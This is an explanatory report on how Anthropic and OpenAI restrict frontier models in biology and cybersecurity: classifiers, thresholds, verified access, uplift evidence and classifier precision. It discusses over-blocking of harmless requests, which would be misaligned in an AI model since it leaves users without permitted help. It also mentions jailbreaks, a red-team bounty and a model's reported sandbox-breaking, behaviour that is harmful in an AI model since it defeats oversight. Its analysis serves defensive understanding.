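# Restricting frontier AI models in biology and cybersecurity, and what it does to predictable behaviour for customers

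## What is restricted, and what customers mean by consistent behaviour

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sell access to theirs through their own apps and through an application programming interface (API), which lets another firm's software send requests to the model and receive answers. Since 2025 both companies have put extra restrictions on their strongest models, first in biology and then in cybersecurity. A restricted request may return a refusal, an answer from a weaker model, or an error. Firms that build products on these models therefore have to plan for failures that depend on the subject of the request, a kind of failure that is rare in ordinary software.

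### Dual use

A *dual-use request* is one whose answer could be used for legitimate work or to cause serious harm, depending on who has it. People with either aim can make the request in exactly the same words.

An example from biology is gene therapy, where researchers re-engineer adeno-associated viruses to carry some treatments into a patient's cells. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it described a test in which its models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of this virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from Dyno Therapeutics. The new models, which had no specific training for the task, beat specialised protein models. Both a gene-therapy lab and someone trying to design a dangerous virus would want this skill. Anthropic says shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result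 is far from showing that a model can design a pathogen.

Legitimate and harmful uses overlap even more in cybersecurity. Anthropic and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, built a test that gives a model a collection of crashes in an old version of Firefox and asks for an exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw behind a crash to take control of the program. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials and Claude Opus 5 in 131. (A *system card* is the document a provider publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards.) A browser maker can use such exploits to see which crashes to patch first, and an attacker can use them against people who have not updated. The test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so an exploit that works there is not enough by itself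 to break into a real machine.

Providers try to prevent *uplift*, which is when a model helps someone cause harm in a way that other sources, such as a search engine, could not. They therefore allow a good deal of information that is available elsewhere. Anthropic designed the biology safeguards it introduced in 2025 to prevent long chains of help that would take someone through making a weapon, not to keep the chemical formula of a nerve agent secret, since anyone can look that up.

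### Four layers of restriction

The innermost layer is the model's training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) describes this training fairly fully for one coding model. OpenAI trained the model to help with most security questions, to refuse harmful actions such as writing malware for use on other people's systems, and to answer high-risk dual-use requests only in part, leaving out the dangerous detail. A *model refusal* is a case where the main model itself declines to help.

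Training alone does not make a model refuse every harmful request. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to answer as if its safeguards were absent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in the company's own collection of cyber jailbreaks, and its successor GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. That is a large improvement, but the remaining 8.5% may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

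So both companies add a second layer, a *safety classifier*, which is a separate automated system that reads requests and outputs and can stop the main model from answering. For cybersecurity, both use two stages. At Anthropic, a small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A language model trained for the job then assesses that traffic, and its result and the probe's together determine whether the conversation is stopped. OpenAI starts with a fast classifier that only identifies the topic, then uses a slower reasoning model to sort the text into categories ranging from low-risk dual use to harmful action.

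A *block* occurs when a classifier stops the requested model from answering. The customer may then get an error or a *fallback*, in which a less capable model answers the request. The difference between a refusal and a block matters to software developers because a refusal arrives as ordinary text written by the model, whereas a block comes from outside the model and can carry a signal that a program recognises.

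A classifier can wrongly block a request outside the restricted scope (a *false positive*) or let through a request inside it (a *false negative*). Providers can also deliberately block a band of probably harmless requests, called the *safety margin*, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic widened this margin for Fable 5.1, citing the model's improved ability at cyber tasks. When the margin blocks a customer's harmless request, the classifier is working as intended, even though the block looks like a malfunction to the customer.

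The third layer monitors accounts over time. OpenAI records strikes against an account, sends serious cases to expert reviewers, and may warn the user, cut off advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. A company whose product serves many people can attach a "safety identifier" to each request, so that OpenAI can act against one end user without affecting the others. Monitoring over time requires records, so Anthropic retains all traffic on Fable, Mythos and later models of similar capability for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. This rules out *zero data retention*, under which the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs. Some firms want that arrangement for the kind of confidential data that hospitals hold.

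The outermost layer is *verified access*, meaning programmes that relax restrictions for people or organisations after the provider has checked their identity and purpose. OpenAI opened one for cybersecurity on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic had already outlined much the same arrangement in its October 2024 plan, which is still online (Anthropic, 2026). The plan included access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring after the fact, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks.

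### How a capability threshold triggers restrictions

The layers apply more strictly to some models than to others. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework define levels of dangerous capability in advance and attach safeguards to them. Anthropic describes the principle as "if-then": if a model exceeds a given level, for example in biology that could help someone build a weapon, then stricter safeguards apply.

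In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model Anthropic released under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Earlier Claude models ran under ASL-2, which relied on training the model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. ASL-3 added real-time classifiers on inputs and outputs, and stronger security against theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need these protections, but its policy also requires them when the company has not yet shown that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold for needing them.

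Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised it again in May. It now distinguishes two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and a model reaches it if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

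Whether a model has reached such a level is a judgement based partly on test scores. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran many of its tests on an earlier version without safeguards, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. On a set of virology questions that include images, the model scored 0.58, while the average expert scored 0.221. Biology experts who worked through attack scenarios with it gave its help a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given a Claude model a 4. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities and places it below CB-2, with some stated uncertainty. Anthropic had called the CB-2 verdict for the earlier Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models.

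Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal.

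ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, became OpenAI's first deployment at the High level in biology in July 2025. High-level cyber safeguards followed in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, which passed the warning marks on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. It completed 80% of the attack scenarios in one test, which used simulated networks, against 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI considered such results necessary but not sufficient for High, and applied the safeguards because it could not rule the level out. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that OpenAI also could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. By 1 September OpenAI had firmer evidence, including a chain of exploits that started from a web page and ran commands on the computer running the browser, and it designated Astra its first Critical model.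 It released Astra two days later.

Customers can use a threshold as a warning that restrictions are coming, but it is a poor guide to which requests will be restricted. Anthropic judged both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 to be below the CB-2 threshold, but still restricted dual-use research biology far more widely than it had for Opus 4. In cybersecurity, it places Mythos 5.1 in the lower of two risk tiers but still blocks offensive uses for the general public.

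Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published similar frameworks, with thresholds for biological and cyber misuse. Classifiers and account enforcement run on the provider's servers, so they don't cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run elsewhere. A downloaded model has only its refusal training, which a user with modest skill can train away. The advantage for customers is that no provider can change their copy.

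### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as are the 5.1 versions of September 2026. Fable is open to the public and has the full set of classifiers. Mythos is for vetted people and organisations, and Anthropic lifts different safeguards depending on the user. Under the June plan, it would remove the cyber restrictions for security partners and the biology and chemistry restrictions for biology researchers.

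When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests where the classifiers trigger, and about as well as Mythos 5 elsewhere. The company did not publish separate cyber results for Fable 5.1 because they would have been almost identical to those of Opus 4.8.

Anthropic said at launch that, on average, under 5% of Fable 5 sessions had a fallback. A particular customer's rate could be very different, because the model at the time handed over most requests related to biology and chemistry. A payroll company might never notice the classifiers, while a genetics lab would trigger them constantly.

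OpenAI offers the model under one name, Astra, but what it will do depends on the account. At first, only selected testers can use it for the most advanced cyber work, and it refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk.

### Four things customers call consistency

Customers may mean four different things by consistent behaviour, and a service can easily provide some without the others. They may want the model they asked for to be the one that answers (*model identity*), similar requests to be treated alike whoever sends them (*equal treatment*), or a request that works in spring to still work in summer (*stability*). Or they may accept that requests sometimes fail, but want each failure reported in a documented form that software can detect (*announced failure*).

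For example, a firm that sells software to hospitals might let pharmacists and laboratory staff ask a frontier model questions through its product, while its engineers use the same model to check their code.

A pharmacist uses a firm's software, which runs on Fable, to ask how a viral gene therapy behaves after thawing. The biology classifier blocks the request, and Opus 4.8 answers instead, with a notice that the software can read. Every other public customer would get the same result, and the rule has been in place since Fable's release. The behaviour is inconsistent only in model identity, because the firm chose Fable and a different model answered. The answer may well be correct, but the firm tested Fable for clinical use and has never tested Opus 4.8.

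Next, one of the engineers asks Astra how an attacker might get past the product's login page. A competitor asks the same question and gets a full answer, but the firm gets a refusal because months of security testing have led OpenAI to assess its account as higher risk. Both replies came from Astra, the policy has not changed, and the firm can see that it was refused, but it has lost equal treatment. A provider that runs a verified access programme cannot fully promise equal treatment, because the programme exists to treat identical requests differently.

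Even a welcome change, such as a looser restriction, can undermine stability. Suppose the firm has arranged for every blocked microbiology question to go to a human specialist. The provider then narrows its biology classifier, as Anthropic said at launch it hoped to do as soon as possible, and the questions are no longer blocked. The named model now answers them for all customers, so the provider has no failure to announce. But because the firm's software relied on the block to send questions to the specialist, hospital wards are now receiving answers that nobody at the firm has reviewed.

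Announced failure depends on what the provider sends back when it intervenes. Anthropic committed to telling users about every fallback from Fable. If OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions pauses an Astra task, a ChatGPT user may be able to review the action, but an API task stops. A program can handle a stop if it can tell it from a finished job, but it can do nothing about *undisclosed weakening*, in which the provider deliberately makes an answer worse without telling the user. If a provider did this to questions about dangerous bacteria, the hospital firm would still get replies from the model it named, on the same terms as everyone else and with no change from last month. But a laboratory technician would take a vague answer as the best the model could do, and the software would have no reason to pass the question to a specialist.

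## Deciding which biology and cybersecurity requests to block

A provider first has to write the scope, which describes the requests it wants to block. Anthropic's scope for Fable is mostly a list of subjects and tasks. OpenAI writes more about the harm it wants to prevent, and its cybersecurity rules depend heavily on whether the user has permission to do the work. Customers can compare their requests with a list of subjects, but will find it harder to predict how a provider will judge their intentions.

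### The lines in biology

When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it wanted to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses, according to Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. A year later it was no longer certain that a narrow scope was enough, because its models had become better at real scientific work and it worried that well-resourced attackers would seek help with risky biological research. So it launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries, knowing that many of them would be harmless.

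In August, Anthropic changed which biology requests Fable blocks, after rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable now answers everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and biology coursework, and helps healthcare professionals with more of their clinical work. It still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. A help page, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, adds drug design to the list and advises against using Fable for professional biology research. Fable may well answer a hospital pharmacist who asks how to store a gene therapy, but it is unlikely to help a researcher design one.

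Fable 5.2 followed in November 2026. In Anthropic's early testing, it blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, but it still blocks most biology research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

OpenAI's general rules are much shorter and ban using its services to develop weapons, including biological ones. The best public description of how it treats biology in detail concerns ChatGPT Agent. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, recounts that OpenAI and its outside experts concluded that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of sustained work with an AI system. OpenAI therefore concentrated on patterns of prolonged misuse and on the steps where help would be most dangerous. It also graded biology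 content on a traffic-light scale, with direct requests for help with bioweapons rated red.

Customers can learn less from this about whether a particular request will fail. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes the company's approach to dual-use cases as conservative and acknowledges "high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims.

### The lines in cybersecurity

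Fable 5 blocked almost every kind of dual-use security work. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began to allow one important part of this work, the search for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use). Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists three tasks that stay blocked: writing exploits, penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses), and scanning binaries (compiled programs, which people can run without the source code) for vulnerabilities. Fable 5.2 still restricts exploits and penetration tests and still blocks some vulnerability research on binaries, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug*.

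| Request from a member of the public | Fable 5, June 2026 | Fable 5.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms, lab results, biology coursework | Mostly blocked | Answered |
| Virology, toxicology, molecular design | Blocked | Mostly blocked |
| Finding flaws in source code | Blocked | Answered |
| Finding flaws in binaries | Blocked | Partly blocked |
| Writing exploits, penetration testing | Blocked | Blocked |

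OpenAI starts from the user's conduct and defines cyber abuse as compromising the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system. The definition includes dual-use work done with malicious intent, without proper authorisation, or beyond the authorisation given. Under this rule, a penetration test is abuse unless the tester has a contract with the system's owner.

OpenAI cannot see the contract, so in practice it sorts accounts by level of access. For ordinary accounts, it lists secure code review, threat modelling and patching as the main uses. The first tier of verified access adds vulnerability triage and malware analysis, and the second, for approved organisations, adds "controlled vulnerability research". A team that hunts for unknown flaws can therefore start on Fable without applying for access, while OpenAI steers the more advanced versions of that work towards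 approved customers. The difference is only a matter of degree, because ordinary code review also finds flaws.

### Why permission matters in one field and not the other

The owner of a computer system can consent to an attack on it, which removes most of the harm. Biology has no equivalent, because nobody can consent on behalf of everyone a pathogen might infect. A laboratory's licence may be good evidence that its staff are careful, but a method for making a virus more infectious is just as dangerous once it leaves the building. This is a good reason to base decisions about blocking biology requests on the knowledge requested rather than on who is asking.

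Even in security, a model cannot confirm from the conversation alone that a user is authorised, because anyone can type "I own this server." The content of a request also reveals little about the sender. OpenAI investigated a Korean-language operation that used ChatGPT while developing malware. Much of what the operators asked for was ordinary programming work, such as help with browser extensions, a sample privacy policy for an app store, and cryptocurrency connections that were not working. OpenAI found no evidence that they had gained any capability beyond what was already public.

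A provider can block requests by task, regardless of authorisation, as Anthropic does for Fable. This treats every member of the public the same, but it also blocks requests from honest penetration testers. Checking customers beforehand serves those testers better, but the provider then no longer treats everyone equally.

The restriction on binaries may be a compromise between the two. A company checking its own product usually has the source code, while someone with only the binary is often studying another company's product. Having the source code is therefore evidence of ownership, but very rough evidence, because anyone can read the source of an open-source program and malware analysts have a legitimate need to work on binaries.

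### Vaccines, snake venom and a bug report

Anthropic uses live vaccines to illustrate how hard it is to decide which biology requests to block. Making a live vaccine requires growing the same pathogen it protects against. Under the current scope, a nurse can ask Fable which patients should avoid a live vaccine, and a student can ask why a weakened virus produces immunity. An engineer at the vaccine plant who asks how to get more virus out of a cell culture should expect a block, because that is a virology question. The engineer's purpose is as good as the nurse's, but a technique that raises the yield of a weakened strain may also work on a dangerous one, and no rewording of the question will produce an answer that is useful only for vaccines.

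Anthropic's other example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. The restrictions cover requests about isolating the toxin, which is toxicology, and about designing a better drug from it, which is molecular design, but not a doctor's question about the dose, which is clinical.

The block is harder to defend for venom chemistry than for the vaccine, because a venom toxin can kill the person who receives it but can't spread to anyone else. If mass casualties are the main concern, venom chemistry deserves a lighter rule than growing viruses, yet both are blocked. Captopril shows that helpful and harmful research can involve the same steps, but not whether the harm is bad enough to justify a block. That is hard to judge when the scope is defined by whole subjects, because toxicology includes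 nerve agents as well as snake venom.

Bug reports are the hard case in security. A researcher might use Fable to find a flaw in an open-source library. The volunteers who maintain the library receive many reports, some of them wrong, so they ask for a proof of concept, which is a small program or input that demonstrates the flaw. The easiest proof to write makes the library crash. A more convincing proof is an exploit, which takes control of a program that uses the library.

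No sharp boundary separates finding a vulnerability from exploiting it. One of the tests that Anthropic ran on Fable 5 scores results on a five-step scale, from 0.2 for a crash to 1.0 for hijacking the program's flow of control. The published rule allows finding and forbids exploiting, so the limit must fall somewhere on that scale, but the researcher won't know where until a request is blocked. OpenAI's rule seems friendlier to a researcher who attacks the library on her own laptop, because she needs nobody's permission to do so. Her authorisation covers only that laptop, though, and the finished exploit works on every machine that runs the same version.

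The maintainers also can't count on much time once the flaw is public. Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). That speed is equally a reason to keep the public from using models to write exploits and to get proofs to maintainers fast. The researcher can send the crash with a written explanation of why it is serious, which will often be enough. When it isn't, she needs verified access or has to write the exploit herself.

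### What the evidence on uplift can justify

Deciding which requests to block based on uplift requires evidence that the model provides uplift. In biology, the available evidence consists of tests of models, judgements about experts, and one randomised trial with beginners.

The viral-shell test that Anthropic published with Fable 5 belongs to the first kind. The candidates were unpublished, so the models could not have memorised the answers, which makes the test good evidence of real skill in a dual-use field. The later Mythos 5.2 went further, developing a method that accurately predicted the structure of 28 of 34 such shells, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026).

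But neither result compared how well people did a task with and without the model, so neither measures uplift. They give a provider reason to be cautious about requests to design or modify viruses, but no reason to block a question about a blood test.

In August, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift". In the June system card, it had specified well-resourced threat actors and assumed a model without safeguards. It also judged that the model was below the CB-2 threshold, so it evidently thinks a model can help such actors a good deal before it can replace their best specialists.

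Some of the supporting evidence comes from exercises with experts, such as one that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes from the latest system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants had 16 hours to work with Mythos 5.2 on a research problem about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 people working on bacteriophages and 14 of the 16 working on rare earths said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

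The quality of the work was less impressive. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often overestimated how new an idea was. The figures for time saved also rest on estimates of what would have happened without the model, which are weaker evidence than a measured comparison. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not clearly said what result would have put it above that level.

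SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reached a similar view. It found that the model gave experts meaningful uplift on dual-use tasks, although they still had to supply judgement that the model lacked. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* adds that without the safeguards on OpenAI's API, the model occasionally gave hazardous information without being asked for it, such as an analysis of the pandemic potential of different viral mutations. This supports a separate block on virology, since the model's training did not reliably prevent it from sharing such material.

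The best evidence suggests that AI models do not help beginners complete laboratory tasks like those needed to produce a virus. In a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026, 153 novices attempted a sequence of such tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the whole sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without.

The trial is better designed than anything else described here because it randomised its participants and had them do real laboratory work. But the percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. By a rough calculation, the true effect of AI could be anything from lowering the success rate by nine percentage points to raising it by six, so the result is compatible with AI nearly doubling the rate. The trial is evidence against claims that AI had already turned beginners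 into virologists by mid-2025, when the models it used were current. Those models came about a year before Fable 5, so the trial doesn't show how a 2026 model would affect a beginner's success, and it did not study experts.

The evidence is strongest for experts who ask research-level questions, which is where Fable's biology line has been since August. It was weakest for the everyday questions that Fable also blocked at launch. Anthropic's argument for blocking those was instead that a broad block was the quickest safe way to release the model.

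### Is broad blocking worth its cost?

The argument for broad blocking starts from how bad the worst case could be. Anthropic holds that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. OpenAI argues that it is unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. This argument is persuasive up to a point, because a mistake that kills very many people can't be corrected in the next release. A provider should therefore accept many false positives to prevent such a mistake.

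Severity alone can't determine which requests to block, because almost any biology question has some remote connection to a pandemic. The decision should also depend on how much an answer adds to the chance of one. Explaining a cholesterol result adds nothing, so the only reason to block that question is that the classifier can't yet distinguish it from dangerous ones. The safety margin should therefore shrink as classifiers improve.

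Anthropic's claim of uplift concerns well-resourced attackers, who are also best able to search for a jailbreak. For this reason, one commentator quoted by SC Media called Fable's safeguards "speed bumps rather than barricades". Slowing these attackers down is still useful, especially if the provider notices their attempts, but the benefit is smaller than the worst-case argument seems to imply.

The worst case is usually less extreme in cybersecurity than in biology, but a block that would only delay a vaccine researcher may, for a defender, leave a flaw open to attackers. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, said that Fable 5 at launch rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. Practitioners told SecurityBrief UK that routine terms such as "CVE", the label for entries in the public catalogue of known flaws, often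 triggered a fallback. Anthropic's decision to allow vulnerability finding in Fable 5.1 makes sense as a response, since a defender can patch a flaw as soon as someone finds it, while an attacker still has to write the exploit.

The next premise is that a broad block lets everyone else have the model sooner. Anthropic says that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. The narrower biology classifier arrived about eight weeks after launch, which supports this. In the meantime, customers in other fields could use Fable 5, and biologists could still use the Opus models.

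However, Anthropic compares the broad block only with delaying the launch. It could also have launched with the narrow biology block it had used on earlier models, and the case against that option rests on the uplift evidence. That evidence is good enough to justify the broader block for virology and molecular design. For questions about coursework and symptoms, Anthropic also had to argue that it had no precise classifier ready, which will no longer justify the block once it has one.

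Blocking biology requests prevents some useful research, and Anthropic's own results show how much may be lost. Protein binders are small proteins that latch onto a target in the body, and finding one is an early step towards many drugs. In typical campaigns, 10 to 15% of designs bind, compared with nearly 50% for Mythos 5.1 across 12 targets. Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model, but biologists using it can't get that help.

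How much the biologist loses depends on which model answers instead. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), the restricted Mythos Preview and the generally available Opus 4.8 each worked on a set of targets for 48 hours, with hit rates of 26.7% and 22.6% respectively. Opus 4.8 also succeeded on TNFα, an important target in inflammatory disease, where Mythos Preview failed. On this task, a researcher limited to Opus 4.8 would have lost little, and so would an attacker with the same needs.

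A rule that restricts only the top model can miss a lower model that is better at a dangerous skill. This problem had become more visible by November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% on a binder-design test without safeguards, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%. Opus also beat Mythos 5.1 on both cyber tests in the same comparison. Anthropic can reply that it judges models on their overall abilities, and that the public version of Opus has safeguards too. That is a fair answer, but it implies that restrictions should apply to any model with the dangerous skill, including those below the top one.

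Verified access is the providers' main answer to lost research. It will help the researchers who get it, but others may be left out. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, an academic who uses the company's models for genomics, teaching and laboratory planning argues that useful scientific capabilities should not be limited to people at selected institutions. OpenAI's life-science programme is limited to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. A broad block therefore does the most harm to small laboratories and independent researchers, who have the least proof of good purpose to offer.

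### The open-weight objection

None of these blocks apply to open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. If attackers can soon download a model that gives the same help without a classifier, customers are putting up with blocks in exchange for a few months of protection.

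Anthropic's reply is that defenders can use those months. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations so that they could find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Firefox is the best example of this working. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Help Net Security that each round of work with newer Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. He also said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1, which suggests that defenders need a new head start with each model.

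A head start also helps only the people who can use the model during it. A hospital's software supplier outside the programme gains nothing from the delay if its security questions to Fable get blocked. Anthropic has tried to solve this by giving customers the model's results without access to the model. Its Claude Security product runs a Mythos model over a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches, and the customer can't ask it for an exploit. For patching one's own code, this seems better than blocking or open access. It doesn't help with penetration tests, or with any task whose useful result is itself dangerous.

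Blocking still provides protection after the seven-month lag, because the closed models have improved by then and the block covers their new capabilities. Open-weight models undermine only the case for continuing to block older capabilities.

AISI's estimate is about cyber tasks, so we can't use it to judge how quickly open-weight models catch up in biology. The head-start argument is also weaker in biology. Mozilla can send a patch to its users in days, but nobody can make people immune to a pathogen that doesn't exist yet, and building vaccine capacity or disease surveillance takes years. A few months' delay in biology is valuable mainly because attackers have the help for less time.

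OpenAI expects advanced cyber capability to spread beyond the few companies that have it now, and has made wider access to defensive tools the centre of its security plan. If that capability reaches free models, a provider that justifies its blocks by uplift should remove the block on any task a free model can do equally well. A closed model provides no uplift on such a task, even though the task is as dangerous as before.

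## Building and tuning the classifiers that enforce the line

Once a provider has written a scope, it needs software that can apply it to every request while the customer waits. Anthropic and OpenAI train language models to do this because a list of forbidden words would work badly. A nurse and a weapon-maker may both type the name of the same bacterium. Anthropic has described its method in two research papers, which help explain why Fable's blocks have changed so much since June 2026.

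### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic starts with what it calls a *constitution*, a list in ordinary English of the kinds of content to allow and restrict. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about chemical weapons. The restricted list includes acquiring, purifying and scaling up production of restricted chemicals. The allowed list includes common medications, the properties of household chemicals, and high-school chemistry.

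The allowed list matters as much as the restricted one, because a classifier trained only on forbidden examples could learn to flag chemistry in general. The researchers call a description of permitted content essential for limiting wrongful refusals.

The researchers next turn the rules into examples. A language model without refusal training writes requests for every category on both lists, then writes harmless and harmful answers to them. Another model removes any example where the first one refused by accident. To get more examples, the researchers translate and paraphrase the remaining ones, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and have a model invent new attacks. Finally, they add a large pool of ordinary harmless requests from contractors, not from customers' conversations.

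They then train a language model on the labelled examples. The 2025 system had two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the main model's answer. Classifying the answer is harder because it must be done before the answer is complete. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer there, so a customer may see a reply break off halfway.

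For cybersecurity, Anthropic started from real violations instead of a purely synthetic set. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, the company altered these exchanges to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most, then repeatedly added attacks from automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks that a model carries out alone, since those make widespread abuse possible. That choice is reasonable, but it also means the classifier has been trained heavily to flag long coding sessions, and many paying customers use the model for such sessions.

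### Precision when harmful requests are rare

The *false-positive rate* is the share of requests outside the scope that a classifier blocks, and the *false-negative rate* is the share of requests inside the scope that it lets through. The *precision* is the share of blocks that are correct. It measures how likely it is that a blocked customer's request was rightly blocked, which neither of the other two rates does.

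Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, and its classifier is meant to block only the 100 that are harmful. The classifier catches 95 of them, so its false-negative rate is 5%. It also wrongly blocks 1% of the other 999,900 requests, or about 9,999. It therefore judges about 99% of all requests correctly, but only 95 of its roughly 10,094 blocks stop a harmful request, which is a precision of 0.94%.

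In general, if *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

When *h* is tiny, improving *c* hardly raises precision. A classifier that caught all 100 harmful requests would still have a precision of about 1%. One that caught 95 would need a false-positive rate below 0.01% for half its blocks to be correct.

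Real scopes are wider than this because they cover dual-use work as well as clear attacks. Suppose that 10,000 of the million requests fall inside the scope, most of them from honest virologists, and that the classifier has the same error rates. It now makes 9,500 correct blocks and 9,900 wrong ones, so its precision is 49%, although the classifier itself is no better than before. Still, at most 100 of the 19,400 blocked requests came from someone with a harmful aim. The provider can truthfully report that about half its blocks are correct, even though more than 99% of them affected customers who were doing nothing wrong. Complaints about "false positives" often mix up blocks of requests outside the scope with blocks of customers who meant no harm.

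### Moving the threshold

A classifier produces a score, and the provider chooses the score at which to block. The middle row below repeats the first example, and the other two use invented figures to show the usual pattern.

| Score needed for a block | Harmful requests caught, of 100 | Harmless requests blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 29,997 | 0.3% |
| Medium | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
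| High | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |

Lowering the threshold from medium to low catches four more harmful requests but blocks about 20,000 more harmless ones, or 5,000 for each extra catch. Whether that is worth it depends on what the four requests could lead to. It might be worth it for a pandemic pathogen but surely isn't for routine malware. Lowering the threshold is also one way to create a safety margin.

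Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds by first deciding how many false alarms to tolerate. They tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts within fixed limits. One limit was that false positives could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public chatbot dataset. Anthropic seems to have had the opposite priority when it launched Fable 5. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made the safety margin for cybersecurity much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users.

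### What the first system refused and cost

The first version that Sharma and colleagues tested refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's consumer app, which would have made it useless as a product. But about 183 people attacked it for an estimated 3,000 hours or more, with rewards of up to $15,000, and none of them found a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions.

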